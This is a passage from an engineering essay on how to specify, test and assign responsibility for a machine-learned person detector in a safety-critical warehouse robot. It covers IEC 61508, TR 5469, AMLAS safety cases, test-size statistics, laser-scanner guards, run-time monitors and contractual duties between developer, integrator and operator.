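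The first premise is true of only some duties. Developers need a specification to decide whether a test has passed, and integrators need one to decide whether to accept the product. But the integrator must look for hazards before any specification exists, and an investigator can judge that search by asking whether a competent team would have thought of a kneeling picker. The operator's daily checks, the assessor's independence and the developer's duty to list known faults don't depend on a definition of "person" either. Boeing's most serious failure with MCAS was in its hazard assessment, and no specification for the software would have excused it.

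The second premise is true if "complete" means a rule that covers every possible picture. The difficulty seems even greater under TR 5469, because a safety function is defined by its specification, so a vague specification can also undermine the definition of tolerable safety. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because an incomplete specification makes only some failures impossible to judge. If the detector often misses people who stand upright in good light, the developer has failed to meet a stated requirement, whatever the specification leaves out about cartons.

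### How much a partial specification can do

Nobody fully specified perception before learned detectors either. The scanner's specification covers a rod, and engineers assume that whatever works for a rod will work for legs in jeans, boots and wet overalls. But they understand how light reflects and how their code handles it, so they can predict what will happen between the cases they tested. A learned detector's success on one kneeling picker is much weaker evidence that it will detect the next one.

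A better approach is to give the network a task that engineers can specify. TR 5469 describes a warehouse robot that carries materials and has a camera-based protective stop. Its neural network estimates the distance to everything in view, and conventional software checks whether anything is too close, so the network never has to recognise a person. Engineers can measure the correct distances for every picture with a laser, and TR 5469 suggests relating the network's performance to existing standards for safety sensors. The network can still be wrong, for example about a shiny floor. The robot will also stop for the plastic wrap again, so the integrator loses one reason for buying a camera.

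Another reply is to set a requirement for the whole system, such as that the robot must not hit anybody. This requirement is clear, and an investigator can easily tell when it is broken, but to divide the work, somebody has to turn it into requirements for the parts. In a driving example, *From Failure to Alignment* gives the perception component the goal of always detecting a crossing pedestrian and the braking component the goal of braking when there is one. No detector always succeeds, so a developer whose contract says "always" breaches it with every miss. The contract could set a detection rate instead, but then one miss doesn't prove a breach, because a detector that meets its target will occasionally miss somebody.

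An investigator can partly get around this problem because the detector will make the same mistake when given the same pictures. The developer can rerun the saved pictures from the accident through the detector, then stage similar scenes with different people, cartons and lighting. If the detector misses 1 in 50 kneeling pickers in conditions that its specification covers, it misses more than the agreed rate allows, and the accident can't be put down to bad luck.

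Engineers can also write useful requirements without defining what counts as a person. For example, the robot must stop for any object closer than half a metre. If the detector recognises somebody in one image, it must also recognise them in the next unless something hides them. Shifting an image slightly sideways must not change the detector's result. Each rule catches some dangerous errors, and conventional software can enforce some of these rules while the robot runs.

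Better methods could help engineers write down more requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and people's unstated expectations. It proposes using large AI models to suggest requirements from this material, and consistency checks, evidence and human review to establish whether they are valid. This might well have turned up the carton, but it wouldn't produce a rule for every picture.

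The argument's conclusion is therefore much too strong, but part of the argument is correct. A detector can miss someone within its operating domain, in a situation that nobody listed, even after every firm has worked carefully. The parties then have to argue about whether the requirements and data were good enough, with few agreed criteria for deciding. Some philosophers would call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

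### Failures with nothing broken

The car industry has a standard for some of these cases, ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers functional insufficiencies, which are hazardous limitations of a function that is working as built. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a coding error.

An insufficiency can lie in the specification, if it doesn't require the detector to recognise people behind cartons, or in performance, if the detector can't do this reliably despite the requirement. Neither causes harm until a triggering condition occurs, such as low sun through an open loading door. Engineers are supposed to look for these conditions, estimate the risk, and improve the function or restrict its use. They also have to search for unknown hazardous situations, and keep reducing both known and unknown dangers until the remaining risk is acceptable.

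Distinguishing gaps in the specification from gaps in performance helps an investigator find out who left work undone. The investigator can trace a specification gap to whoever analysed the hazards and wrote the requirements. A performance gap can be traced to the developer if it concealed or never measured the limitation, and to the integrator if it knew about the limitation and used the detector anyway.

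IEC 61508 covers some of the same problems, because a forgotten requirement is a systematic fault. It is poorly suited to cases where a detector works as well as anyone knows how to make it but still misses a person, since there may be no mistake to find and correct. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but the robot's integrator could use its method.

Pavlitska et al. (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, check which standards cover five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation to new situations and poor robustness to small changes. They mark ISO 26262 as covering none of the five and ISO 21448 as covering several. A standard marked as covering a weakness deals with it but does not solve it.

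### Technology classes and usage levels

A table entry in the 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction above SIL 1, but it does not ban AI in general. The robot's detector corrects no faults, so the entry doesn't strictly apply to it, and the edition has no other rules for learned components. TR 5469 notes that the entry is under review.

TR 5469 offers a way to sort uses of AI, though as a technical report it gives guidance and imposes no requirements. It first sorts the technology into three classes:

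- Class I: developers can build and review it under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III: nobody knows of methods that would be sufficient.

Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The code that multiplies the network's numbers is ordinary software and belongs in class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

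The usage level describes what the AI does:

| Level | Use of AI | Possible warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The detector decides whether the robot stops |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions | A network looks for signs that the scanner is wearing out |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A language model helps write the stopping software |
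| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decisions possible | A language model helps write a maintenance display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A camera slows the robot near people, so the scanner has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A program predicts how many parcels will arrive |

Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level, and so can any technology at level D. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs additional requirements suited to its use. The report offers no route for class III technology at those levels. Except at level D, the AI must also finish learning before it enters service, so the robot's detector could not keep training on data it collects in the aisles.

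### Classifying the robot and a hydrogen forecaster

The robot's camera detector is at level A1 because its output alone determines whether the robot stops. TR 5469 puts the warehouse robot in its own example at A1 and in class II. The network in that example only estimates distance, which is easier to specify than the detector's task, but the report also puts a system that has to recognise pedestrians in class II. On that basis, the detector is class II.

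A component belongs in class II if developers can identify suitable methods, but identifying a method doesn't show that it works well enough. In the pedestrian example, the methods listed for specifying the pictures are selecting them by hand and active learning, in which the network's results help choose what people label next. TR 5469 doesn't specify how many pictures are sufficient for its warehouse robot. A developer who can't determine this number for a SIL 2 stop should treat the detector as class III or change the design.

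The integrator could keep the laser scanner for stopping the robot and use the camera only to slow it when people are near. The camera would then be at level C, provided that the risk was acceptable without it. If the camera missed somebody, the scanner would still have to stop the robot, and the parties would already know how to specify that function.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) classifies a real design. The paper's system would help human supervisors while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. Several neural networks estimate the size of a leak from early sensor readings, and a statistical model then forecasts where the gas will spread and how certain the forecast is. The supervisors can act before the concentration becomes flammable. If they don't, a conventional emergency shutdown cuts off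 the fuel without using the AI.

Flehmig and colleagues assign the forecaster to level D because the shutdown is independent. Level C seems a better fit. The forecast is meant to let people act early and avoid a shutdown, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A falsely reassuring forecast could lead supervisors to wait, and the shutdown would then have to act more often than its designers assumed. Reclassifying the forecaster as level C would require additional measures for class II technology and rule out learning in service.

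Their data also show how a training set can specify a different environment from the one where the system will be used. They found no open data on hydrogen leaks in the relevant room of a ship, so they trained and tested the models on leaks in a rectangular channel. On average, the forecasts were off by nearly twice the sensors' margin of error, which is promising for the channel. They acknowledge that the developer of a system for ships would need data from ships or a validated simulation.

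### What the third edition will cover

The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to these classes. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British Standards Institution's page for the 2025 draft of Part 1, gives the proposed scope. The standard would apply to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope leaves out class III software, although according to a note, the concept of SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class.

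The draft of Part 3, on software, doesn't match this. The scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* includes class I and then "class II and III", with no condition on either. Read literally, that would allow software for which, according to TR 5469, no adequate methods are known. This looks more like a drafting error than a decision, since the two parts also give different clause numbers for the same definitions. Users must apply Part 3 together with Part 1, so the narrower wording in Part 1 is safer to rely on.

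The final draft may have fixed the mismatch, but IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1 does not reproduce the clause. Until IEC publishes the text, it is unclear whether class III software is allowed.

The new edition won't explain how to specify a detector. In the 2025 draft of Part 3, IEC addresses AI only in the scope, where it refers to outside guidance. The draft has an annex on "data driven systems", but its headings are about systems that users configure with parameters, and none mentions training.

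The detailed requirements are therefore left to TS 22440, which AI and functional-safety specialists are writing together. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside the functional-safety standards, according to the German standards body DIN, and Part 3 will contain examples, according to BSI. The ISO/IEC catalogue lists Part 3 as still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October.

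If IEC publishes the third edition in early 2027 and TS 22440 is not ready, the detector's developer can call it class II but will have no finished set of extra requirements to meet. An integrator who buys the detector before then should write the operating domain, the miss rates for each group of people and the labelling rules into the contract.

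## Showing that a learned component is good enough

A miss rate in a contract is useful only if someone can show that the detector meets it. For the robot, that rate is one miss in 18 million encounters, or one missed stop per 1,000 robot-years. The most direct evidence would be a very long test.

### How much testing the miss rate needs

As with ordinary software, showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is no higher than *p* takes about 3 ÷ *p* tests in a row without a failure. The table applies this to the busy warehouse and to a quiet one where each robot has 2,000 encounters a year.

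| | Busy warehouse | Quiet warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per robot per year | 18,250 | 2,000 |
| Tolerable miss rate | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Failure-free encounters needed | 55 million | 6 million |
| Time for 100 robots in service | 30 years | 30 years |
| Time to stage them at ten seconds each | 17 years | 2 years |

The quiet warehouse can tolerate more misses per encounter (5 in 10 million), but its robots meet people less often, so a fleet of 100 needs 30 years either way.

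Even these figures are optimistic. A detector that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing the test without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be nearly 30 times better than the target. One miss raises the number of encounters needed in the busy warehouse from 55 million to about 87 million. Retraining the detector to correct the fault restarts the count, as a bug fix can for ordinary software. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that the same applies when a firm adapts a ready-trained network, because the extra training changes the network's internal numbers and makes the earlier validation obsolete.

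Nobody could run the robots among people for 30 years to find out whether they are safe unless something else stopped them whenever the detector failed.

### Why a real test set proves less than its size suggests

Developers mostly test on recorded pictures, but pictures from the same encounter are not independent tests. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 300 in a ten-second encounter, all showing the same person in the same coat. At that rate, a million pictures cover about 3,300 encounters, enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,100. If the developer filmed fifty volunteers walking past again and again, the number of independent tests may be closer to fifty.

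Random sampling also tests rare cases poorly. If 1 encounter in 10,000 involves a kneeling person, a random sample of 100,000 encounters includes about ten of them. A detector that misses one kneeling person in ten has a 35% chance of detecting all ten, even though its misses of kneeling people alone would be about 180 times what the target allows.

The developer can deal with this by staging the rare case. After 30,000 varied kneeling encounters without a miss, it can claim that the detector misses at most 1 kneeling person in 10,000, which adds only 1 miss in 100 million to the total. The ordinary case needs far more tests. People who walk upright in good light account for nearly every encounter, so the detector has to be almost perfect on them, and showing this would take tens of millions of tests. The developer also can't stage a case that nobody has thought of.

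Then the conditions change. A trained network's errors are systematic, like those of any software, so its chance of failure depends on how often the pictures it gets wrong turn up. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expresses this as a sum:

P(failure) = the sum of P(*x*) over every input *x* that the network gets wrong

The miss rate therefore depends on the building as well as the detector. Suppose the warehouse company moves its fast-selling goods to the bottom racks, and the share of encounters that involve a kneeling person rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The same detector still misses 1 kneeling person in 10,000, so it now misses 1 encounter in a million because of kneeling alone, which is 18 times the whole allowance.

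Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, faced the same problem with a driverless regional train. Researchers don't yet agree how finely to describe the conditions a train will meet, and a cautious description requires an impractical number of test samples. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest working through a list of known weaknesses of learned components instead, such as poor performance in fog or wrong labels. For each weakness, the team writes a requirement that can be marked as met or not met, such as that a set number of independent experts have approved the reasons for the network's design.

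This is close to what IEC 61508 does for ordinary software, and Schnitzer and colleagues compare their tables with the standard's annexes. Working through the list is good evidence of care, but, as with the standard, it doesn't produce a miss rate, and the list includes only weaknesses that somebody has already noticed.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known way to organise such evidence is AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, which a team may have to repeat when a later stage uncovers a problem. AMLAS assigns the work to safety engineers and machine-learning developers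 but does not divide it between firms. The last column shows who would probably do the work if one firm sells the detector and another builds the robot.

| Stage | Evidence | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Hazards, description of the robot and site, safety requirements for the detector | Integrator |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits for the network, and a check that they match the safety requirements | Developer, with the integrator |
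| 3. Data | Data requirements and the reasons for them, the data sets, a log of how staff collected them | Developer; a separate team for the verification data |
| 4. Training | Log of design choices, the trained network, internal test results | Developer |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers never saw, and any mathematical proofs | Verification team independent of the developers |
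| 6. Deployment | Log of assumptions, checks of the hardware, integration tests, plans for monitoring | Integrator, then operator |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for a self-driving car's stop-sign detector. The detector is an illustration rather than a product, but the example includes enough numbers to show where the difficulties lie.

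The safety requirements come from an analysis of the whole car. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The safety case explicitly assumes that these requirements are correct. If the robot's integrator forgot about kneeling pickers, the detector's developer could complete all six stages correctly and still have a worthless argument.

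**Requirements.** The team turns those three limits into a target that a network can be trained to meet. In this case, the detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real signs and how accurately it locates them. The detector must reach the target across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction.

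As with the robot's encounters, the developer has to limit misses per sign as well as per frame, because a detector that never sees one sign in twenty can have the same per-frame miss rate as one that sees every sign but briefly loses each of them.

The team collects three sets of data: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. The ranges of conditions such as rain and fog make 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every combination that can occur. In the example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to remove the signs that British roads don't have. There are also too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. Both changes introduce assumptions that an assessor can question.

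Training involves some chance, so the developers train many candidate networks and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They record this choice in a log, along with others such as starting from a network already trained to drive a truck. After an accident, the log may be the only record of why the developers accepted more missed signs in return for fewer false stops.

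In verification, people independent of the developers test the chosen network on data kept back from development. If developers see those results and adjust the network to improve them, the data no longer provide a fair test. The verifiers should also test difficult conditions, such as a combination of fog, low light and a half-hidden sign. Deliberately hard data reveal weaknesses but don't show how often the detector will fail in ordinary use, so a developer that wants both kinds of evidence needs two sets of data. Mathematical proofs can show that small changes to a picture won't change the network's answer, but the methods can't yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

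**Deployment.** The car's small computer needs a lighter version of the network that stores its numbers less precisely. The team has to repeat the tests on that computer because the network that passed is not quite the one that will run in the car. Monitoring then continues for as long as the car is in use. When hospitals began using an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, staff found a hazard that the original analysis had missed: the system could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team working on that system had to go back to the hazard analysis.

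AMLAS makes gaps easier to see but takes a lot of work. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an early safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues criticise the amount of manual work and find that AMLAS mainly covers development. They prefer safety cases that also record "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the robot, a defeater could be that all the verification pictures came from the same three warehouses. The team must answer each defeater or openly accept the risk.

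None of this closes the gap between the evidence and a target of 1 in 18 million. Paterson and colleagues list how to set precise safety measures for a network among the open questions. Research examples also tend to have far looser targets. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* uses a simulated delivery vehicle with a collision probability of 0.1 per mission. The collision is with an obstacle, not a person, but that rate would still be too high for a working warehouse.

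### A detector with a target that tests can reach

Pai's example includes a target that a developer could realistically test. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "no entry" signs, and a neural network alerts the crew if they are about to enter a forbidden area. A failure to alert counts as "minor" because the pilots are also looking for the signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault-tree analysis allows the network to miss 4 signs in 10,000 flights, which Pai converts to 2 in 10,000 signs because an average flight passes two signs.

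The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the detector has to detect the sign from 85 metres. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 while it brakes, which leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. In that time the detector examines 12 pictures, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in enough of them.

Suppose the system recognizes a sign if the network detects it in at least six of twelve pictures. If the misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in 12% of pictures and the system would still overlook only about 2 signs in 10,000. But twelve pictures taken within 1.2 seconds are nearly identical. In the worst case, the network detects a given sign in all of them or in none, so it could miss the sign in only about 2 pictures in 10,000 to achieve the same result. The independence assumption changes the requirement by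 a factor of 600, so it needs its own evidence.

If the limit for each sign is 2 misses in 10,000, the developer needs about 15,000 different encounters with signs and no misses, which would take a lot of taxiing but is feasible. The robot's detector needs 55 million, because the robot has no backup for its camera, while the aircraft relies mostly on its pilots for safety. The quality of the networks has little to do with the difference.

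### What the standards for cars and aircraft ask for

Car makers already have a published document on the subject, while aviation is still waiting for its own.

| Document | Covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's first rule proposal | Trustworthy AI in European aviation | Comments closed in March; replies pending |
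| EASA's concept paper, issue 03 | Guidance, including advanced automation | Proposed in June 2026 |

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's existing functional-safety process to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. Chen and colleagues say it requires developers to identify hazards specific to AI, define the boundaries of the AI component, check the quality and coverage of the training and test data, and monitor the component in use. The York team lists ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported, and a developer with a good AMLAS safety case would probably have much of the evidence already. For cars in which one network does everything from camera to steering, Chen and colleagues doubt that following standards is enough to justify safety, because the available standards are not yet validated for such new technology.

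The aviation standard has two names because a joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International, formed in 2019, is writing it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with another committee meeting on 7 December, so a further delay wouldn't be surprising. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

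Aviation standards may end up requiring more than car standards in one respect. Ordinary aircraft software has to meet a level of development rigour but not a failure rate. Pai expects regulators to require both a level of development rigour and a numerical target for behaviour from learned components. That seems right, since a network's misses can be measured in a way that a forgotten line of code can't. But Pai also finds that current guidance doesn't explain how to derive a network's limits from the safety target.

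The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the rules that such a standard would support. EASA describes its first proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and that a second will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA has also added to its concept paper reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "Level 3" AI, its term for advanced automation. An aircraft system that acts with no person present, as the warehouse robot does, would belong at Level 3, which the first proposal does not cover.

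### Letting a guard carry the safety claim

Nobody can test the robot's detector to 1 in 18 million, so the practical answer is to stop relying on it for that number. Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup without machine learning can reduce how much must be shown about the learned component. The integrator bases the SIL claim on a conventional guard that can stop the robot whatever the detector reports. The obvious guard is the laser scanner, with the camera only slowing the robot near people (level C in TR 5469).

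The scanner can't see a worker who leans down from the rack above, which was one reason for buying a camera. But the guard makes that problem much smaller. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 involves somebody above the scanner's sweep, which is 1.8 a year for each robot, and the parties let a tenth of the tolerable misses come from this group. The calculation is:

- tolerable misses = 0.1 × 1 in 1,000 years = 0.0001 a year;
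- tolerable miss rate = 0.0001 ÷ 1.8 = about 1 in 18,000 of these encounters;
- failure-free tests needed = 3 × 18,000 = about 55,000.

The camera still has a safety function of its own for these people, so the integrator can't treat it as a mere convenience. But the developer can now test the claim in weeks, because 55,000 encounters at ten seconds each take about 150 hours. The volunteers have to vary enough for the encounters to count as separate tests.

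A guard works best when a simple measurement reveals the danger, when it has its own sensor, power and processor, and when stopping is safe. These conditions more or less hold for a robot in an aisle. But if the scanner and the camera sit behind the same window, one smear of grease can block the view of both.

A guard that recognizes less than the detector will usually cause needless stops, such as braking for plastic wrap, and staff who get tired of this may bypass it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a car in which the guard and the learned layer exchange information. The guard alerts the planner to obstacles that the learned layer missed, so that the car can steer around them instead of stopping. The learned layer sends lane positions to the guard, so that the car doesn't brake for an obstacle in the next lane. The simulated tests used both situations, with ten runs for each arrangement.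 Sending lane positions to the guard needs great care, because a wrong position could make the guard ignore something directly ahead. An integrator that adopts this design has to show that the guard stays safe when the learned layer is wrong.

### Monitors that watch the detector

A run-time monitor is a kind of guard that uses fewer resources. It has no sensor of its own and checks whether the detector's output makes sense. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built one for a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. Their rule required anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

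In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, glare, fog and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one of those 29, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged the disappearance because the car had already been tracking that pedestrian.

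In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the rules and suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. That rule works in a simulator, where the true identity of each object is available, but on the road the monitor has only the detector's output. A monitor of this kind can catch output that wavers or contradicts itself, but not an error that stays the same from the first frame to the last.

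The samples are also small. The monitor caught 29 of 31 cases, so its true detection rate could be as low as 79%. The observed rate would cut the risk by a factor of about 15, but a rate of 79% would cut it by a factor of less than 5, so an integrator could not base a SIL 2 claim on this result. The 100 quiet scenarios are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, which would stop the robot needlessly nearly twice a day. The monitor is useful alongside a guard that has its own sensor, but it would be a poor replacement for that guard.

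### When there is no guard to build

A laser can measure whether something is in the way, but no simple device can tell whether a sign says "stop" or a scan shows cancer. A checker for those tasks would need to be about as capable as the network, and would probably be another network that makes some of the same mistakes. For example, two networks trained on pictures from the same warehouses may both miss the same kneeling picker.

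In other cases the check exists, but the system has no safe way to act on it. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause the crash it was trying to avoid. As alternatives to a full stop, Yang and Wang describe switching to a simpler backup that can keep going, or continuing with restrictions, such as a lower speed and a larger gap to the car in front. Both need a component that can still detect its surroundings well enough to drive, so the backup has to meet much of the original target.

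Where a guard is possible, the integrator takes over most of the proof from the detector's developer, who no longer has to show a miss rate that nobody can test. The integrator has to show that the guard covers the hazard, acts in time, doesn't fail together with the detector, and stops the robot rarely enough that people leave the guard switched on. The integrator also has to find the people the guard can't see. The main argument for this design is that such work is familiar for conventional equipment, and an assessor can check it with a test rod and a stopwatch. A developer that sells a detector "for use with a guard" should still give the integrator its measured miss rates, because they determine how often the guard will have to act.

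### What millions of miles can show

Firms with large fleets can also compare their crash records with those of human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

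In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no worse than the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. They concluded that test driving alone could not show this before the cars went on sale. Waymo's cars have now covered about 275 million miles, with paying passengers for much of that distance.

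For injuries, the record is strong evidence. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 210 injuries over the same distance, and an 82% reduction would leave about 37. These are not Waymo's own counts, because rates on city streets differ from the national rate, but chance can't explain a difference that large. Waymo itself chose which drivers counted as "comparable", and that choice might explain part of the difference, but it would have to be badly wrong to explain all of it.

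Deaths are too rare to support the same conclusion. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 5% chance of causing none and about a 20% chance of causing at most one. A fleet twice as safe would probably cause at least one and so fail Kalra and Paddock's test. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but only if the cars' worst mistakes become rarer along with their ordinary ones, and 270 million miles is too little driving to show that.

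The record also applies only to the software and roads that produced it. Waymo changes its software, so each release accounts for only some of the miles. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, so the episode does not appear in the injury figures, although it showed that a hazard remained after the earlier miles of driving.

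The robots' owners can collect similar evidence faster if they keep the laser scanner. Whenever the scanner stops a robot for somebody the camera missed, the controller can save the pictures, so the developer learns of the miss without anyone being hurt. A hundred robots would provide about 1.8 million comparisons between camera and scanner in a year. If the camera missed nobody, that would support a miss rate of 1 in 600,000, which is 30 times the target rate but far better than any test set of volunteers could support. The scanner can't detect people above its sweep, so the developer still has to stage the 55,000 encounters for them.

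## Dividing the duties for a learned component

The laser scanner's developer made or checked nearly everything that determined how the scanner behaved, but a camera detector's developer often depends much more on other firms. Suppose it starts with a neural network that another company, the model developer, has already trained to recognise everyday objects. It buys 200,000 labelled warehouse pictures from a data supplier and pays a specialist firm to fine-tune the network (train it further) on them. A mistake by any of these suppliers could make the robot miss a kneeling picker, and the supplier may not know that a robot depends on its work.

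*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) connects this difficulty to the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is responsible. A database of patient records, for example, may contain the work of unknown staff at different clinics over many years.

The robot's integrator can't make agreements with all these people. A workable rule is that the detector's developer answers to the integrator for everything inside the detector, just as the scanner's developer answers for its chips and compilers. The detector's developer then contracts with its own suppliers for what it needs from them.

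### A table of duties

This division assumes that the developer sells the detector to an integrator, which builds it into a robot for a particular warehouse.

| Duty | Who should have it | Compared with conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hazards and set the tolerable miss rate | Integrator, with the operator's information | Carries over |
| Define the operating domain | Developer states what it tested, and integrator compares this with the site | Needs changing |
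| Record where the data and the original network came from | Data supplier and model developer, with checks by the developer | Needs changing |
| Write the labelling rules | Developer, using the integrator's list of hazards | No natural owner |
| Label the pictures | Data supplier, with checks by the developer | Needs changing |
| Set the threshold for stopping | Developer sets a permitted range, and integrator chooses within it | Needs changing |
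| Test on site | Integrator | Needs changing |
| Clean the lens, report near misses and control bypasses | Operator | Carries over |
| Watch for changes in the people and surroundings | Operator and developer together | No natural owner |
| Check a retrained network | Developer, then integrator | Needs changing |
| Decide to withdraw the detector | Operator, on its own judgement or the developer's warning | No natural owner |
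| Assess the work independently | Assessor, who now needs to understand machine learning | Carries over |

The operating domain must now also cover how people look and move. A scanner's limits on dust and temperature fit on one page, but the detector may also depend on clothing, posture, shadows and what people carry. The developer can vouch only for the conditions it tested, so the integrator has to visit the warehouse, including at night, and look for conditions missing from the developer's list.

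The threshold is the score at which the detector reports a person. Suppose a robot stops needlessly 20 times a day. A higher threshold would cut that to 2 but raise the share of kneeling people the detector misses from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. If 1 encounter in 10,000 involves a kneeling person, these misses would rise from 1 in 100 million encounters to 1 in 20 million, which is nine-tenths of the allowance of 1 in 18 million. A warehouse manager who asks for fewer stops can't see that the detector would miss more people, so the integrator should lock the setting and treat any change to it as a change to the safety function.

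A test rod is no longer enough on site, so the integrator needs people to walk, kneel and reach in the actual aisles. These staged encounters can reveal that something about the building makes the detector miss people, though they can't confirm a rate of 1 in 18 million. If the detector missed 1 person in 50 there, 300 varied encounters would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one miss. At ten seconds each, they would take less than an hour.

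### Duties without a natural owner

The labelling rules have no natural owner because the people who write them and the people who know the hazards work for different firms. The integrator's hazard study may mention an arm reaching out from behind a rack, but the integrator usually doesn't see the labelling rules. The developer's engineers write them, perhaps mainly to make labelling quick and consistent. The simplest remedy is for the integrator to send the developer its list of hazards and for the developer to show how the rules treat each one. A developer that sells an off-the-shelf detector has no integrator to ask, so it should publish its rules.

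Watching for change is harder. The warehouse company might replace its orange jackets with dark green ones and have no reason to think the change matters. The developer knows that most people in the training pictures wore bright colours, but it may not be told about the new jackets. The contract should therefore list the changes that the operator must report, such as new uniforms, lights or racks, and require the developer to respond before each change takes effect.

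If the robots still have laser scanners, comparing camera and scanner detections can also reveal changes that nobody thought to report. For example, if the cameras on 100 robots normally miss three people a year whom the scanners detect, the chance of three or more such misses in a given month is only about 1 in 460 when nothing has changed. The contract should specify who counts the misses and who investigates them.

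A useful test for assigning these duties is whether at least one accountable person or organisation has both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue for this condition in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* and propose a method for finding where it fails and writing requirements for human oversight. In a trial, experts rated the method's results higher than those of an existing method on six of seven quality measures, but most participants were students and the trial did not use real industrial projects.

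Withdrawal fails that test for the robot. The warehouse company can switch the robots off, but only the developer may understand how serious a newly discovered weakness is. Both also have a financial reason to wait, because the warehouse company loses money while its robots stand still and the developer may have to compensate its customers if it tells them to stop. The contract should let either firm order a stop, set a deadline for obeying it, and specify who pays for the lost time.

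### What the safety manual has to add

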